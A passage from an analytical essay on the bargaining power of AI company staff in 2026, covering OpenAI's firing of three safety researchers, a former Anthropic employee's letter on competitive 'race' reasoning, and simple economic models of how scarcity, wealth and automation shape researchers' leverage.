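On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing," which the July statement made popular. After their dismissal, the three sent the company's safety oversight bodies a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the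 July statement.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further specifics, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings with METR.

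The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- **Wang** said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been using the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
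- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

All three denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information*, a news site.

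The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Both sides could be sincere. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so what they considered normal practice could have looked like a violation to someone else. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to control what outsiders received, because executives who can't rely on staff to stay within agreed limits will be less willing to let independent investigators in.

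The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up whichever account is right. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in unvested shares and would accept an expected loss of up to $50,000 to raise a concern with an outside evaluator. If she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that she will lose her job for it, the expected loss is $10,000, so she goes ahead. If the firings raise her estimate to one in 100, the expected loss is $100,000, so she keeps quiet. Clear rules would reduce that fear, and the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

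They also asked OpenAI not to make its models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They no longer had work to withhold, so they depended on publicity and on their former colleagues. Wang urged employees to take a stand. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

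### The argument for staying ahead

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit in the late summer of 2026. On November 26 he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), asking them to question some of the beliefs behind the company's success. He accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that it recruits altruistic people. But he worries about an argument that such people find persuasive: if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then altruism requires keeping it ahead, and that can justify weakening a safety policy.

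Coxon had described the same belief in September, when he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought no one else would act responsibly. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

The argument has some merit. Suppose an employee thinks the risk of catastrophe is 8% if Anthropic leads the field. If Anthropic races, it has a 50% chance of leading, but competitors speed up in response, which adds two percentage points to the overall risk. If it holds back, its chance of leading is only 10%. Whether it should race depends on how high she thinks the risk would be if a competitor led.

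| Risk if a competitor leads | Overall risk if Anthropic races | Overall risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| 13% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 16% | 14.0% | 15.2% |

In this example, someone who puts the danger from competitors at 16% should keep building, even though she expects a 14% chance of catastrophe. So Hubinger's and Marks's decisions to stay do not show that they were insincere about the risk. But if the person in the example comes to see competitors as only slightly worse than Anthropic, she should conclude by the same reasoning that the company should hold back.

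Zarkesh thinks this gives both the company and its staff a reason to keep believing the worst of competitors. Staff who took a more charitable view of OpenAI would be less comfortable with their own work, and he was deeply unsettled by the thought that work he was proud of might have done harm. He recognized the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left. Bénabou's model of denial predicts something similar, but in that model the comfortable belief is about the company's own project rather than its competitors.

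According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. An employee who accepted each step because competitors were worse could end up supporting a strategy she would have rejected when she joined.

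One would also expect this history if the company had learned from experience. Competitors might have advanced just as fast without Anthropic, and keeping a commitment it made when it was small might later have done more harm than good. Zarkesh's change of mind is not decisive either. He spent three months talking to people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, and may have replaced one set of shared assumptions with another.

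Anthropic's general answer to its critics is that it competes to improve the industry. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a "race to the top", in which it would show that careful development can succeed commercially and make companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to that vision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, it matters a great deal which company leads.

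Zarkesh himself credits Anthropic with choices that a company interested only in staying ahead would have avoided. It let in external evaluators, delayed its next large pretraining run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These actions are better evidence for Anthropic's reply than the spokesperson's words.

A further test came within days. OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text, as a possible basis for an agreement to limit the pace of progress. Zarkesh called this an olive branch, but warned that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any such measure and might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes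 models capable and is easy to game. Zarkesh had acknowledged some of the same weaknesses, so Kaplan's objections alone don't show that Anthropic is biased. It will be more informative to see whether Anthropic accepts a measure that puts it at a disadvantage.

### Whether staff caused the changes

Leaders changed course after researchers with scarce skills objected, but the safety incidents and a growing public backlash happened at the same time. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to both, and that they preferred to shape regulation once it seemed inevitable.

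The order of events at OpenAI suggests that staff pressure alone was not enough to make Brockman cancel his donation. Employees were funding his opponents before the June primary, but he did not cancel until September, after the Hugging Face incident. The incident may have changed his mind directly. It may also have strengthened the staff's position, because researchers' objections are harder to dismiss once a break-in has actually happened.

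Staff pressure more plausibly explains small concessions than large ones. Canceling a donation or supporting a state bill does a company little harm compared with losing several leading researchers. Delaying a new model does much more harm, and the pauses in training followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits or new laws even if no employee had complained.

Most of the staff who feared a catastrophe kept building AI. This limits their influence, because if people stay while believing that the work could kill everyone, a leader may reasonably doubt that they would leave over a lesser matter. Some of them may have stayed because they feared that someone less careful would replace them.

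### Scarcity, wealth and devotion

Much of the reporting attributes the power of AI researchers to their scarcity, but scarcity alone would only get them higher pay. Suppose a decision is worth $10 million to a company, and losing a particular researcher would cost it $20 million. If she leaves, she forfeits $5 million in unvested shares, but she would give up $6 million to avoid taking part. The company can expect her to resign, so it drops the plan. Changing any one of three facts reverses the result:

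- If the company could replace her for $4 million, it would go ahead and let her leave.
- If she had few savings, she might be willing to give up only $500,000, so she would stay.
- If she cared nothing for the mission, she would have no reason to leave over the decision, and might use her position to ask for a raise.

Having scarce skills probably protects the people who build models more than those who study their dangers. Losing a pretraining expert may delay a company's next model, but losing a safety researcher may not delay it at all, unless the company or a regulator requires her approval first. Whatever its reasons for dismissing the three researchers in October, OpenAI evidently thought it could manage without them.

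Wealth makes people freer to leave, but some wealthy people do not feel secure. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that clients with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. Coxon, who kept his OpenAI shares, could give up his Anthropic shares more easily than a colleague whose only wealth was in Anthropic. Staff can also use their money to press their leaders without resigning, as those who donated to Bores did.

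### How automation would change staff leverage

Some researchers worry that their bargaining power will decline as AI systems do more of the work of developing new models, according to Axios. They therefore have a private reason, as well as a public one, to want automated AI research to slow down, which makes the July statement weaker evidence of devotion to the mission than it first appears. (Those with large shareholdings might gain more from automation than they would lose in pay.)

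Automation could worsen a researcher's outside option and make her easier to replace. Besley and Ghatak's model separates the two effects. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to a company and 0.4 to a researcher, with a wage floor of zero. The leader is considering a change of mission that would raise the value of success to 0.9 for the company but lower it to 0.2 for the researcher. A newcomer who liked the change would value success at 0.4. The table shows the company's payoff.

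| | No change | Change, same researcher | Change, with a newcomer who likes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outside option (0.245) | 0.350 | 0.280 | 0.420 |
| Poor outside option | 0.360 | 0.303 | 0.423 |

If the company has to keep the same researcher, it rejects the change in both rows. A worse outside option for the researcher does not by itself allow the leader to abandon the mission, because the researcher would still put in less effort.

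Having a poor alternative does make the researcher more vulnerable. With a good alternative, she would leave unless the company raised her bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, which would keep her payoff at 0.245. With a poor one, her payoff would fall from 0.180 to 0.151 even after the company adjusted her bonus in its own interest. If it left the bonus at 0.2, her payoff would fall to 0.080, and she would still stay. She therefore could not credibly threaten to resign, and only her reduced effort would restrain the leader.

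Easier replacement frees the leader more. The company gains from the change in both rows if the newcomer likes it. If the original researcher stays until the newcomer arrives, the company in the first row gains as long as it replaces her before the project's halfway point.

An AI system could weaken the researcher's position even if it were worse at the job. Suppose it succeeds half the time, costs 0.08 to run and works equally hard under any mission. Under the old mission it would bring the company 0.32, so the company would prefer the researcher, who succeeds 60 or 70% of the time. Under the new mission it would bring in 0.37, which is more than the company gets from her under the old mission, so the leader would change the mission and let her go.

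Before that point, automation might give the remaining researchers more leverage. Losing someone who directs AI agents doing the work of ten people would hurt a company more than losing someone who does only her own work. But a company that depends on 50 people instead of 500 can also choose them more carefully for their agreement with its leaders.

Researchers who expect to lose influence have good reason to seek constraints that don't depend on it. A law such as California's auditing bill would bind a company even after its staff became easy to replace. A voluntary policy gives less protection because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.
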